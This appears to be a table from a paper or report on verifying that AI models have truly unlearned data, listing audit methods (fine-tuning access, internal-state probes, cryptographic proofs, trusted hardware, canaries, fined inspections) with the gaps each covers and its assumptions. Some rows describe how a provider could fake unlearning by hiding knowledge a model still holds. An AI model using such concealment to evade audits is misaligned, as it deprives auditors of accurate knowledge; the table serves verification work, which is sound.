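| Permission to fine-tune | Suppressed knowledge may show in no answer | Nobody built the model to resist relearning, and the retained data don't supply the answer |
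| Internal states | A provider can fake answers without changing what the model holds | The probe works on this kind of concealment, and the inspected model is the one in service |
| Cryptographic proof of training and unlearning | A finished model doesn't reveal which data produced it | The agreed algorithm really forgets, and no copies exist outside the committed record |
| Trusted hardware | The same, without the cost of proofs | As for cryptographic proofs, and the manufacturer and its chips are trustworthy |
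| Canaries planted before training | The auditor doesn't know how often a model without the data would guess right | The provider treats the canary like the rest of the forget set |
| Inspections with fines | Certainty about a single model is out of reach | The chance of detection is well above zero, and the expected penalty exceeds the gain from cheating |
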